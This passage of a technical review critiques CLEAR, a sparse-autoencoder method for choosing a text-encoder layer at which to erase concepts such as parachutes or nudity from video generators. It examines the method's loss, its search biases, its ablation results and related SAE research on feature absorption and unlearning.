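where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature and $\gamma$ sets the strength. At layer D, the target part of the positive code $(1, 1, 4)$ is $(0, 0.75, 4)$. With $\gamma = 1$, the subtraction would leave $(1, 0.25, 0)$, which is close to deleting the parachute.

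For their main nudity result, however, Xie and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10. In the example this gives $(1, -6.5, -36)$, so the method pushes the activation far in the opposite direction. It also applies the same subtraction to prompts that never mention the target. A prompt with the code $(4, 1, 0)$ has only 1 unit of feature 2 and would lose 7.5. The subtraction can therefore do considerable damage if the specificity mask wrongly marks a feature as target.

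### Features that count as specific by mistake

Feature 2 in the example has an activation of 1 on both positive and negative prompts, so it carries no information about the target. CLEAR still counts it as 75 per cent specific, because the mask compares a feature's activation on negative prompts with that of the most active feature, not with its own activation on positive prompts.

This can distort the choice of layer. Suppose one feature in a layer has an activation of 4 and sixteen others each have an activation of 1, on positive and negative prompts alike. These features cannot distinguish prompts that mention a parachute from prompts that don't. But $S_{uni}$ is $4 + 16 \times 0.25 = 8$ and $S_{spe}$ is $16 \times 0.75 = 12$, so the loss is 0.51. Layer C scores worse, at 1.23, even though its third feature responds to the target. The loss therefore partly rewards layers that spread their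 activation over many weak features. Basing the mask on the difference between a feature's positive and negative activations would avoid this.

A very large feature would also distort both erasure and the loss. If one feature had an activation of 1,000 on every prompt and the rest were near 1, each of the others would get a specificity of about 0.999, and erasure would subtract nearly everything except the large feature. That feature would also dominate $S_{uni}$, so the loss would mostly measure its size relative to the others. Delisle and Tan found such extreme activations in language models that generate text, but they did not study T5 encoders. An easy check is to leave out the first token of each text, which reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B.

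### The choice of negative prompts

The masks also depend on what the negative prompts contain. Suppose the negative prompts at layer D included kites and hang-gliders, and these raised feature 3 from 0 to 2. The masks would become $(1, 0.25, 0.5)$ and $(0, 0.75, 0.5)$, and the loss for the same positive prompts would rise from 0.23 to 0.78. An engineer could then choose a different layer even though the encoder had not changed.

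Xie and colleagues build their pairs in two ways. The negative prompt for parachutes omits the object, while the one for Van Gogh substitutes another painter. One Van Gogh pair describes classical figures with fragmented forms, once in the style of *The Starry Night* and once in "Caravaggio's naturalistic style". Substitution makes features for painting in general count as shared, because both prompts activate them. With omission, a feature for things falling from the sky could count as specific to parachutes, because it would be more active with the parachute than without it. The scores for these two concepts therefore measure somewhat different things.

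### Reconstruction remains in the objective

Xie and colleagues argue against choosing layers by reconstruction quality, but their preference update minimises the sum of the contrastive loss and the reconstruction loss. CLEAR therefore uses separability alongside reconstruction. Xie and colleagues use this combined objective to explain why CLEAR chose block 18 for nudity, even though a linear probe made errors on 0.5 per cent of prompts there and 0.4 per cent at block 21.

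The balance between the contrastive loss and the reconstruction error depends on the scale of the activations. If layer D has a contrastive loss of 0.23 and a squared reconstruction error of 3, while layer C has 1.23 and 1, the totals without the sparsity penalty are 3.23 for D and 2.23 for C, so the update favours C. Dividing every activation by 10 leaves the contrastive losses unchanged but reduces the squared errors to 0.03 and 0.01. The totals are then 0.26 for D and 1.24 for C, so the update favours D. Xie and colleagues add the terms without a weighting constant and describe no rescaling of the activations, so it is hard to know how much each term contributed to their choices.

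*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method without a contrastive term. It also shares one SAE between the layers of a small language model. For each input, a router picks a layer and multiplies its activation by the router's confidence, a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises only the error in reconstructing this scaled activation. No target concept is involved, so the chosen layer depends on the input and not on the concept someone wants to remove. The router could also lower the squared error by reducing its confidence, because halving the confidence cuts the squared error to a quarter if the relative error stays the same.

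Reconstruction also affects the contrastive loss, because CLEAR computes that loss from features the SAE learned by reconstructing activations. A poor score can therefore simply reflect a poor SAE. CLEAR's SAE gets little training for its size. If the batch size of 16 counts prompts, 2,500 iterations cover 40,000 prompts including repeats, or about 1.2 million activations at 30 tokens per prompt. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with much smaller dictionaries on about 82 million activations, also including repeats. CLEAR may need less data because its prompts cover a far narrower range of subjects, but the early scores must still come from a barely trained SAE. The preferences start changing immediately, with a learning rate 30 times the SAE's.

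### Two accounts of how the layers mix

The main text and the appendix describe the SAE's training differently. In the main text, the SAE's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{SAE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big\lVert h_l - \sum_{l} p_l\,\hat h_l\Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert f_l\rVert_1\right].$$

The SAE reconstructs each layer's activation separately, and the weights $p_l$ combine the reconstructions. The equation doesn't specify which layer's activation the combination should match, because $l$ denotes both a single layer and the index of the sum. This ambiguity matters less once one layer has nearly all the weight.

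In the pseudocode, CLEAR instead adds up the original activations from all the layers, without weights, and the SAE reconstructs the total. CLEAR samples a layer first, but the choice doesn't affect the sum. Each activation is a running total, so the unweighted sum would count a token's original encoding about 24 times and the last block's contribution only once. The SAE would never train on a single layer's activations, which it has to process during erasure.

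Reconstruction error can influence the choice of layer only if the reconstructions are weighted. With an unweighted sum, the error is the same whatever the preferences are, so it cannot change them. The weighted version is probably closer to what Xie and colleagues ran, because their variant without the contrastive loss still settled on particular layers. With an unweighted sum, that variant's preferences would have stayed at their starting values. The paper links to no code that would confirm this.

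### Where the method comes from

CLEAR adapts differentiable architecture search, a way to automate the design of neural networks. Earlier methods tested each design separately, and finding a leading image classifier could take 2,000 or more days of processor time. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) reduced this to a few days. Where a designer would choose one operation from a list, the DARTS network computes every operation and averages the results, with weights computed from learnable preferences. Training alternates between updating the network and updating the preferences. At the end, DARTS keeps the operations with the largest weights. CLEAR does the same with layers in place of operations.

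Liu and colleagues took two precautions that CLEAR's pseudocode lacks. They updated the preferences on data they had not used to train the network, whereas CLEAR uses the same prompts for both updates. They also ran the search four times from different random starts and picked the best result after a short retraining, because the outcome could depend on the start. Xie and colleagues count a single run per concept.

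Differentiable search tends to favour options that are easy to optimise. Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, gave DARTS a choice at each connection between a useful operation and one that replaced its input with random noise. DARTS chose noise for five of eight operations, and the error it was minimising still went down. When the alternative was a skip connection, which copies its input, DARTS chose that almost everywhere, and the resulting networks performed poorly.

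Zhou, El-Khamy and Song (2025) argue in *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* that operations without trainable weights take an early lead because their output is consistent from the first step, while the output of other operations is unreliable until they have trained. Hong, Li and colleagues (2022) describe in *DropNAS* how such a lead can grow. An operation that does badly at first gets a lower weight, so it receives smaller gradients and learns even more slowly. They found that large convolutions DARTS had ranked low usually did better than their rivals when trained separately. Shu, Wang and Cai (2019) found in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* that search methods also favor whole networks that train quickly, which do not always perform best on new data.

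In CLEAR, the equivalent would be a layer that the shared SAE learns to represent quickly. Good early scores would increase the layer's weight, giving it more of the SAE's training and raising its scores further. Xie and colleagues describe the SAE as gradually adapting to the winning layer, and they consider this a strength because the SAE ends up suited to the layer where it will be used. But the losing layers then get their final scores from an SAE that has specialised in another layer. Repeating the search from several random starts would show whether an early lead decides the outcome, and the paper reports no such repeats.

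One established remedy, used in *BETANAS* (2019), is to train all the candidates equally often, regardless of the current preferences. Another, used in *DASH* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is to prepare the candidates first, then freeze every weight in the network and train only the preferences. *DASH* chooses a type of attention for each layer of a language model. Each search took about 20 minutes on one processor, but the main results took around 50 searches.

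The corresponding change to CLEAR would be to train the SAE evenly on all 24 layers, freeze it, and then compare the layers. The comparison would not need gradient descent. DARTS uses gradients because eight operations at each of 14 connections give more than four trillion combinations. CLEAR has only 24 options, and one pass through the encoder produces the activations for all of them, so an engineer could calculate the contrastive loss at every layer and pick the layer with the lowest loss. However, an SAE trained evenly on all the layers would probably represent each layer less well than one specialised for that layer.

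This matters for the compute savings that Xie and colleagues report. They say CLEAR takes one training run, compared with 24 for a brute-force search over every layer and 5 for a coarse sweep that tries every fourth layer. (They call the "Manual" method in their results a coarse sweep in the text but a brute-force search in the table's caption.) At two hours per run, the full search would take about 48 hours per concept and the sweep about 10. CLEAR clearly takes less compute than training an SAE for every layer. A fairer comparison would be with a single evenly trained SAE that scores all the layers at once, which would also take about one run.

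## Does selection by reconstruction alone pick the wrong layers?

Xie and colleagues tested this by running CLEAR without its contrastive loss, so that only reconstruction guided the search. The layers this version selected were worse than full CLEAR's for erasing two concepts and slightly better for erasing a third. In other networks, the layers that are easiest to reconstruct are sometimes, but not always, the ones that separate concepts best.

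### CLEAR without the contrastive loss

Xie and colleagues tested three concepts in the video model Wan2.2-5B: springer dogs, parachutes and nudity. For each concept, they compared the block (a layer of the text encoder, numbered from 0 to 23) that CLEAR selected with the contrastive loss, the block it selected without that loss, and the best block from a manual search. They also scored the videos with two automatic predictors, one for technical image quality and one for how attractive people would find the picture. Higher scores are better on both.

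| Concept | How the block was chosen | Block | Generative rate | Image quality | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer dog | No erasure | | 23.6% | 0.656 | 0.606 |
| | Manual search | 12 | 0.0% | 0.622 | 0.599 |
| | Reconstruction only | 15 | 14.0% | 0.746 | 0.560 |
| | With contrastive loss | 2 | 4.8% | 0.642 | 0.605 |
| Parachute | No erasure | | 89.6% | 0.678 | 0.592 |
| | Manual search | 8 | 15.8% | 0.721 | 0.581 |
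| | Reconstruction only | 13 | 27.0% | 0.708 | 0.608 |
| | With contrastive loss | 6 | 18.4% | 0.726 | 0.601 |
| Nudity | No erasure | | 67.3% | 0.691 | 0.555 |
| | Manual search | 16 | 4.2% | 0.561 | 0.449 |
| | Reconstruction only | 14 | 9.4% | 0.629 | 0.520 |
| | With contrastive loss | 18 | 10.9% | 0.681 | 0.490 |

The results for both objects are evidence against selecting layers by reconstruction alone. When CLEAR used only reconstruction, it removed about 41 per cent of the dog's appearances and 70 per cent of the parachute's. With the contrastive loss, it removed about 80 per cent of each.

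For nudity the order reverses, with the reconstruction version removing 86 per cent and the contrastive version 84 per cent. Xie and colleagues conclude that layers chosen by reconstruction fail to suppress the target effectively, but their examples are the dog and the parachute. For nudity, the case for the contrastive loss has to rest on video quality, where the evidence is mixed. Block 18 has the better image quality and block 14 the better aesthetic score. Neither predictor takes the prompt into account, so a sharp, attractive video of the wrong thing can score well on both. The comparison doesn't include a score for how well the videos match their prompts, which would reveal lost content.

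Closeness to the manual search's choice is a poor test of either version. The manual choices, blocks 12, 8 and 16, are all multiples of four, which suggests that the search tried only every fourth block. In a separate series of nudity runs, blocks 6, 10 and 14 all had lower generative rates than block 16. Xie and colleagues point out that CLEAR's choice for parachutes, block 6, is close to the manual choice of block 8. But for the dog, CLEAR chose block 2, ten blocks from the manual choice, while the reconstruction version chose block 15, three blocks away. Block 2 still suppressed the dog much better than block 15 did.

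### Why reconstruction led to the middle

CLEAR chose blocks ranging from 2 to 18 with the contrastive loss, but only from 13 to 15 without it. The narrower range is expected of a criterion that ignores concept labels.

But similar choices don't prove that a criterion ignores the concept. In another experiment, full CLEAR also selected block 18 for cassette players and chain saws, so three of the five concepts with a published choice share a block even with the contrastive loss. These two choices are also evidence against Xie and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary objects are best erased in shallow layers and complex, sensitive concepts in deeper ones.

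The loss may also have favoured the middle for a reason unrelated to reconstruction quality. CLEAR's published equation does not specify which layer's activation the weighted mix of reconstructions should match. If training compared the mix with each layer in turn, the loss would be lowest for the layer whose activations are closest to those of all the others. Each layer adds to the previous layer's activations, so that layer would tend to be near the middle. For example, if five layers had activations of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the SAE reconstructed them all perfectly, the squared distances to the other layers would still add up to 10 from the middle layer and 30 from either end.

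Blocks 13 to 15 are just past the middle of the network's 24 blocks. Xie and colleagues say that these blocks have strong reconstruction fidelity, but they don't publish reconstruction errors by block. Those errors would show whether the blocks were selected because the SAE reconstructed them well or because they were in the middle. If they were selected for their position, the ablation would test only one flawed loss, and we would learn little from it about reconstruction quality as a criterion.

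### A closer look at nudity

For nudity, Xie and colleagues also trained a linear probe at every block and erased the concept at eleven of them. The table shows both sets of results. Prompt agreement is an automatic score, multiplied by 100, for how well the videos match their prompts. It was 23.1 without erasure.

| Block | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
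| Probe error (%) | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Generative rate (%) | 6.2 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 32.9 | 13.4 | 28.0 |
| Prompt agreement | 8.1 | 7.1 | 10.2 | 9.6 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 7.4 | 10.0 | 19.3 | 16.5 | 18.5 |

The probe misclassified 1.0 per cent of prompts at block 14, which the reconstruction version selected, and 0.5 per cent at block 18, which the contrastive version selected. By this measure, nudity was almost fully separable at block 14, which is hard to reconcile with Xie and colleagues' explanation that reconstruction favours blocks that don't separate the target well enough. They give no probe results for the dog or the parachute, where the explanation would matter more.

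Nudity could still share directions with other content at block 14, even though the probe is accurate there. The contrastive loss comes closer to measuring isolation, but the paper does not report its value at each block. Probe accuracy also helps little in choosing among the later blocks. From block 14 on, the probe errors in the table range only from 0.4 to 1.0 per cent, while the generative rate ranges from 1.5 to 32.9 per cent.

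Most of the variation between blocks looks like a single trade-off. Blocks where erasure left more nudity also kept the videos closer to their prompts (the correlation across the eleven blocks is 0.89). Xie and colleagues describe the generative rate as forming a V over depth, with the best layer at the lowest point. In the nudity results, the rate stays low up to block 16 and then jumps, rather than forming a V.

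The low rates at blocks 2 to 16 may partly reflect damage to the videos, since a detector will not find nudity in a ruined picture. Similar damage occurs in image generators. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026, *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*) found that SAEs reliably detected and located concepts, but that changing SAE features directly often pushed activations outside their normal range and caused severe visual artefacts.

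### Comparing blocks at equal strength

Xie and colleagues also varied $\gamma$, the multiplier on what CLEAR subtracts, using CLEAR's selected block.

| $\gamma$ at CLEAR's selected block | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative rate (%) | 28.4 | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| Prompt agreement | 19.4 | 17.5 | 9.3 |

These results allow a fairer comparison between blocks that remove about the same amount of nudity. At $\gamma = 10$, block 18 had nearly the same generative rate as block 8 in the block-by-block series (11.1 against 11.2 per cent) but much better prompt agreement (17.5 against 9.6), which supports the deeper block. At $\gamma = 12$, block 18 had a rate of 3.2 per cent and an agreement of 9.3, and block 6 did slightly better on both, at 1.9 per cent and 10.2. Block 18 may be a good place for moderate suppression but no better than several others for strong suppression.

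Comparing prompt agreement between the reconstruction version's run at block 14 and the run at block 18 would settle the nudity case, but that comparison is missing. The two runs had similar rates, 9.4 and 10.9 per cent, so it would show directly which one did less damage. In the block-by-block series, block 14 had an agreement of only 7.4, but that run erased much more strongly, with a generative rate of 1.5 per cent.

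The rates for the same block differ between experiments, which is itself a problem. Block 18 left 32.9 per cent of frames with nudity in the block-by-block series, 10.9 per cent in the ablation and 11.1 per cent in the main results. A lower $\gamma$ in the block-by-block series could explain this, since the results at $\gamma = 8$ are similar (28.4 per cent, with an agreement of 19.4). But it can't explain block 14, where that series shows stronger suppression than the ablation. Perhaps the SAEs differed. An SAE trained at one fixed block learns only from that block's activations, while CLEAR's SAE starts out shared between all the blocks. If so, the features changed along with the layer, and the results don't isolate the effect of either.

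The aesthetic scores have the same problem: which block looks better depends on the run. Block 18 scored 0.490 in the ablation, below block 14's 0.520, but 0.555 in the main results, above it.

### How much of this could be chance?

The ablation covers three of the 21 individual concepts in the paper and one of its two main video models. Except for artistic styles, Xie and colleagues generated all the videos from a single random seed, 42, and give no error bars. Sharing a seed makes comparisons between methods fairer, because each starts from the same noise, but results from one seed can't show whether the ranking would hold with other noise.

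The samples may also be small. All the published generative rates for objects on Wan2.2-5B are multiples of 0.2 per cent, which suggests that each comes from 500 frames. Neighbouring frames in a video are nearly identical, so the number of independent observations is closer to the number of videos. If each video contributed 50 frames, each rate would come from ten videos.

Results can also vary for reasons other than the choice of criterion. Xie and colleagues trained full CLEAR to erase parachutes using 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 pairs of prompts. The generative rates were 8.2, 15.0, 16.8 and 10.2 per cent, with no clear trend. Their spread of 8.6 points equals the gap between the contrastive and reconstruction versions for parachutes. All four runs did better than the reconstruction version's 27.0 per cent, so the contrastive loss probably does help with parachutes. But the reconstruction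 version would presumably vary as well, and nobody knows by how much.

Erasing at two blocks at once also gave odd results. Xie and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ at 10 at CLEAR's first choice for nudity and added erasure at its second choice with strengths of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. The generative rates were 20.7, 22.5, 30.1, 16.8 and 13.9 per cent, all worse than the 11.1 per cent from erasing at one block. They attribute this to interference between the two changes, which is plausible, but without repeated runs it is hard to say how much of the rise and fall is real.

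Later work on video models has not filled the gap. *EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *CleanVideo* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compare their methods with the same four rivals, none of which is CLEAR. Wang's team chose its layer by probing for one that captured the target well while affecting the video's overall structure as little as possible. This is a third kind of criterion because it accounts for the damage an intervention would do.

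### What the main benchmark leaves open

CLEAR cut the average generative rate for ten kinds of object in Wan2.2-5B from 61.8 to 12.8 per cent, while the best rival, T2VUnlearning, cut it to 24.5 per cent. Average prompt agreement fell from 24.9 to 19.0 with CLEAR and to 19.1 with T2VUnlearning, but some of that drop is unavoidable because the prompts name the object. On the smaller CogVideoX-2B, the two methods suppressed the objects almost equally well, with rates of 7.1 and 7.4 per cent, but CLEAR kept better image quality.

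These are good results for CLEAR, but they are not evidence about how to choose a layer, because CLEAR differs from the other methods in what it changes and how, as well as in where it acts. T2VUnlearning retrains the video generator, SAFREE shifts the prompt's representation away from the target, and NegPrompt gives the generator a description of what to avoid.

How a method removes a concept can matter more than which layer it uses. When Xie and colleagues replaced CLEAR's SAE with a steering vector (the average difference between positive and negative activations), the nudity rate rose from 11.1 to 24.5 per cent, a bigger change than dropping the contrastive loss caused for any of the three concepts. The steering vector did, however, keep the videos closer to their prompts. Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect in HunyuanVideo, where 68.1 per cent of frames contained nudity without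 erasure. Subtracting the target's features reduced this to 51.3 per cent. Using those features only to locate the target in the picture, then guiding generation towards a safe alternative there, reduced it to 7.1 per cent.

### Explained variance and probe accuracy in language models

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether a score computed without training a probe could predict in which layers a probe would do well. Their comparison covered more layers and used more data than CLEAR's ablation. They studied three language models (Gemma-2-2B-IT, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct) and three concepts (sentiment, political leaning and depression).

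For each concept, they collected the activations at every layer for 100 pairs of contrasting sentences, such as positive and negative ones. They pooled the two sides and found the main directions in the activations, along with the energy $\sigma_j$ of each, which is the average squared length of the activations along it. From these they computed two scores, which therefore don't depend on which side each sentence belongs to.

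*Explained variance* is the share of the total energy in the ten strongest directions:

$$\mathrm{EVR}(10) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{10}\sigma_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sigma_j},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in an activation. This is a reconstruction score, because it measures how well the best linear method can rebuild the activations from ten directions. It is close to one minus an FVU, except that the formula doesn't subtract the average activation first. A large component that is the same for every sentence therefore counts as explained.

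The *quota* uses all the directions. It comes from a conceptor, a matrix $C$ that rebuilds the activations under a penalty on its own size. The conceptor keeps a fraction $\gamma_j$ of the activation along direction $j$ (unrelated to CLEAR's $\gamma$), and the quota is the average of these fractions:

$$\gamma_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j + \alpha^{-2}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\gamma_j .$$

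The constant $\alpha$, set to 10, determines how much energy a direction needs before the conceptor keeps most of it. The quota is roughly the share of directions that carry a noticeable amount of energy.

To measure separability, the team trained probes on public collections of labelled text, none of it taken from the sentence pairs used to compute the two scores, and recorded their AUC at each layer. The table gives the correlation across layers between each score and the AUC. A value near 1 means that layers with higher scores also had higher AUCs.

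| Test set | Gemma-2-2B: explained variance | Gemma-2-2B: quota | Gemma-2-9B: explained variance | Gemma-2-9B: quota | Qwen-2.5-3B: explained variance | Qwen-2.5-3B: quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, SST-2 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Sentiment, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Sentiment, tweets | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
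| Partisan news | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Depression, Reddit | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| Depression, clinical | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

In Gemma-2-2B, explained variance tracked separability well, and did so better than the quota did on four of the six test sets. Choosing the layers that were easiest to reconstruct would generally have picked good ones. The relationship was weaker in Gemma-2-9B and absent in Qwen. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues attribute the failure in Qwen to activations that collapse into very few directions. If ten directions explain nearly everything at every layer, the score hardly varies between layers and can't be used to rank them. Delisle and Tan's finding that a single direction dominates the larger Qwen-2.5-7B fits this explanation.

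So a score that ignores the labels can still predict separability. This is consistent with the argument that reconstruction error doesn't measure the concept. The sentences all concerned the concept, and in some models the properties that make activations easy to reconstruct may change with depth along with those that make concepts easy to detect. The score doesn't guarantee this, as the Qwen results show.

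The correlations also have limitations. Three of the six test sets are about sentiment, so they are not independent tests. On the Reddit data, AUC was between about 0.96 and 0.99 at every layer, so even Qwen's correlation of 0.96 concerns differences between layers that are too small to matter much in practice. On the clinical data, AUC was only 0.60 to 0.64, which left little variation for any score to predict. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so there are fewer independent data points than layers.

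The quota also depends on the scale of the activations. For three directions with energies of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, the fractions at $\alpha = 10$ are 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, which average 0.50. If every activation were ten times longer, the energies would be 100 times larger and the average would rise to 0.83, although neither the explained variance nor the separability of any concept would change. Activations tend to grow with depth, so the quota could partly be a measure of depth. It can't measure only depth, because the quota for sentiment in Gemma-2-2B peaked between layers 3 and 10.

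The quota was also close to its ceiling in the Gemma models. With 200 sentences, at most 200 directions can carry any energy, and the sum of the fractions averaged between 196 and 199 across layers, so high correlations there may depend on very small differences between layers. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026), which compared whole image networks rather than layers, suggests that one popular score of this kind rises whenever variance spreads over more directions, whether or not those directions carry useful information.

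### Where the criteria conflict in other networks

The clearest conflict comes from image networks. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained SAEs at several layers of three sizes of DINOv3, a vision transformer, and measured how well their features matched labelled concepts in scene photographs. Later layers were harder to reconstruct, but their features matched the concepts better on all four measures. Choosing by reconstruction error would therefore have favoured the earlier, worse layers. This is stronger evidence than CLEAR's ablation because the study measured both reconstruction and concept matching at each layer and found the same trend in all three networks.

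Language models can show the opposite pattern. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B reconstructed the late layers best, with an FVU of 0.01 to 0.03 at layers 20 to 24, compared with 0.07 to 0.18 at layers 2 to 7. If a concept became easier to separate with depth in this model, as nudity did in CLEAR's text encoder, both criteria would favor the late layers. Whether selection by reconstruction alone is misleading therefore depends on whether reconstruction quality and separability change in the same direction with depth in a particular network.

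A choice near the middle isn't necessarily a bad one either. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) found that middle layers worked best for removing Elon Musk's likeness from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. Earlier work on steering language models also favours middle layers. If selection by reconstruction leads to the middle of a network, it may do well on some concepts by luck.

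Comparing different SAEs at a single layer removes the differences in scale and depth that complicate comparisons between layers. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one place in Gemma-3 1B on three simple language tasks. It measured how often predictions from the SAE's features got the direction of a change in behaviour wrong, and how much was lost by using those predictions to choose between interventions. The correlations between FVU and these errors ranged from −0.11 to 0.03, so SAEs that reconstructed better did not give noticeably better predictions. A measure of how the effects of individual features combine correlated more strongly with the errors, at 0.20 to 0.43.

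## Does training for reconstruction also blur the features an autoencoder learns?

Training for reconstruction often blurs the features, although the sparsity requirement is as responsible as the reconstruction loss. An SAE that can use only a few features at a time can lower its error by merging concepts that tend to appear together. This affects the choice of layer because researchers often judge a layer's separability through SAE features, as CLEAR does with its shared SAE. Experiments with contrastive losses suggest that much of the blurring can be avoided with only a modest drop in reconstruction quality, at least for concepts with labelled examples.

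### How a tight limit on active features merges concepts

Suppose parachutes and sky have perpendicular directions in activation space, and each adds a component of length 1 when present. A parachute appears without sky in 1 per cent of inputs, sky without a parachute in 5 per cent, and both in 4 per cent. The other 90 per cent contain neither. The SAE has two features and can activate only one of them per input.

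With the true features, the SAE rebuilds every input except those that contain both concepts, where it must leave one out and has a squared error of 1. If the parachute feature is replaced with a merged feature pointing halfway between parachute and sky, the SAE can rebuild inputs with both concepts perfectly. Its only error is then on parachutes without sky, which are rare.

| | True features | Merged feature and sky feature |
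|---|---|---|
| Error on parachute alone | 0 | 0.5 |
| Error on sky alone | 0 | 0 |
| Error on both together | 1 | 0 |
| Average error | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| FVU | 31% | 4% |
| Average error with two active features | 0 | 0.005 |

The wrong features have an eighth of the true features' error. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how an SAE with too few active features can reconstruct better with wrong features than with the true ones. In the example, allowing a second active feature reverses the ranking. The true features then make no errors, while the merged feature still fails on parachutes without sky because the SAE can't use a negative activation to subtract the sky.

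A larger dictionary would not solve the problem. With three features, one for parachute, one for sky and one for both together, the SAE could reconstruct everything with one active feature. But the parachute feature would be inactive whenever sky was present, so deleting it would not remove the four out of five parachutes that appear with sky.

The merged feature is also hard to detect. It is active exactly when the input contains a parachute, because the sky feature fits better when there is only sky. Its activation strengths therefore perfectly separate inputs with parachutes from inputs without them. But its direction is half sky, so subtracting it from an input with both concepts removes both.

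### Features with missing examples

Sparsity can distort features even when reconstruction is perfect. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a set of eight evaluations for SAEs, illustrates this with one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both features should be active on "short", and if each has a strength of 1, their total strength is 2.

The SAE can lower its sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature. That feature can then rebuild the activation alone, with a strength of about 1.41. This is called feature absorption, and it can happen whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal".

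The feature for the broader concept ends up with arbitrary gaps. As Karvonen and colleagues explain, it might be active on 95 per cent of words starting with S and inactive on the other 5 per cent, so deleting it would leave the concept intact in some words. To measure absorption, they train a probe to recognise first letters and find the SAE features that best do this. They then look for words that the probe classifies correctly but these features miss, and check whether some other feature supplies at least 40 per cent of the probe's signal.

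### Do better reconstructions come with better features?

Karvonen and colleagues trained seven types of SAE in three sizes and at six levels of sparsity, using one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Five of these types were designed mainly to improve reconstruction, and they were often hard to tell apart on the benchmark's other measures.

The Matryoshka SAE did best on five of the eight measures but reconstructed slightly less well than other types at the same sparsity. Its training requires both the whole dictionary and the first part alone to rebuild activations. This probably reduces absorption because a small dictionary has little room for specific features such as "short", so it needs broad features that work on every example. The advantage was clearest in SAEs with about 65,000 features and may shrink or disappear in smaller ones.

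Some of the evaluations closely resemble concept erasure. In one, the experimenter changes SAE features to try to make a language model treat Paris as a city in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. In another, the experimenter deletes gender-related features from a classifier meant to predict professions. These evaluations are better evidence than reconstruction error of whether features are useful for erasure.

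The results are evidence about how to choose an SAE at a given layer, but they don't show how reconstruction error would rank different layers. The measures can also be misleading. In the first version of the benchmark, standard SAEs had relatively little absorption, but after Karvonen's team improved the training, these SAEs had the most. The team believes the earlier result occurred because many features never activated.

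An SAE might also score well on a network that has learned nothing. Following work by Heap and colleagues, Karvonen's team trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with its final weights and with random weights. The SAEs for the trained network generally scored much higher, so most of the measures seem to depend on what the network has learned.

The exception was a measure that involves deleting the features for one class and comparing the effect on that class's probe with the effect on the others. Probes on the random network were much less accurate to begin with, so Karvonen and colleagues warn that changes in accuracy may not be comparable between the two networks. They designed most of the measures to compare SAEs on the same network. Comparisons between layers could have the same problem, since probes can be much more accurate at some layers than at others.

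### What a single feature can separate

Better training cannot always produce a feature that is active on every example of a concept and nothing else. Zhang and colleagues worked out when such a feature can exist in a standard SAE. Let $C$ be the set of activations with the concept and $D$ the set without it. The convex hull of a set, written $\mathrm{Conv}$, is the smallest region that contains the set and has no dents or holes. One feature can separate $C$ from $D$ if and only if

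$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)}=\varnothing ,$$

where the bar adds the boundary of the region. In other words, a flat boundary must be able to put all of $C$ on one side and all of $D$ on the other.

Several features together can separate a concept that no single feature can, if we count the concept as present only when all of them are active. This requires a weaker condition, that $\mathrm{Conv}(C)$ contain no points or limit points of $D$. For example, suppose activations lie on a line, with the concept between 1 and 3 and everything else at 0 or 4. No single feature can separate the concept, but a feature active above 0.5 and another active below 3.5 can do so together. If the concept is instead at 0 and 4, with everything else at 2, no such combination works.

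These results concern what is possible if someone chooses the encoder's weights freely, and they do not guarantee that training will find suitable features. They also assume a standard encoder, which computes each feature's score as a weighted sum. An encoder with an extra hidden layer can draw curved boundaries, which matters in one of the experiments below.

### SCALPEL: training features to be selective

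Zehavi and colleagues changed the training objective because the reconstruction loss gives low-energy concepts little weight. Their method, SCALPEL, makes a language model forget facts about particular people. They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. It works as follows:

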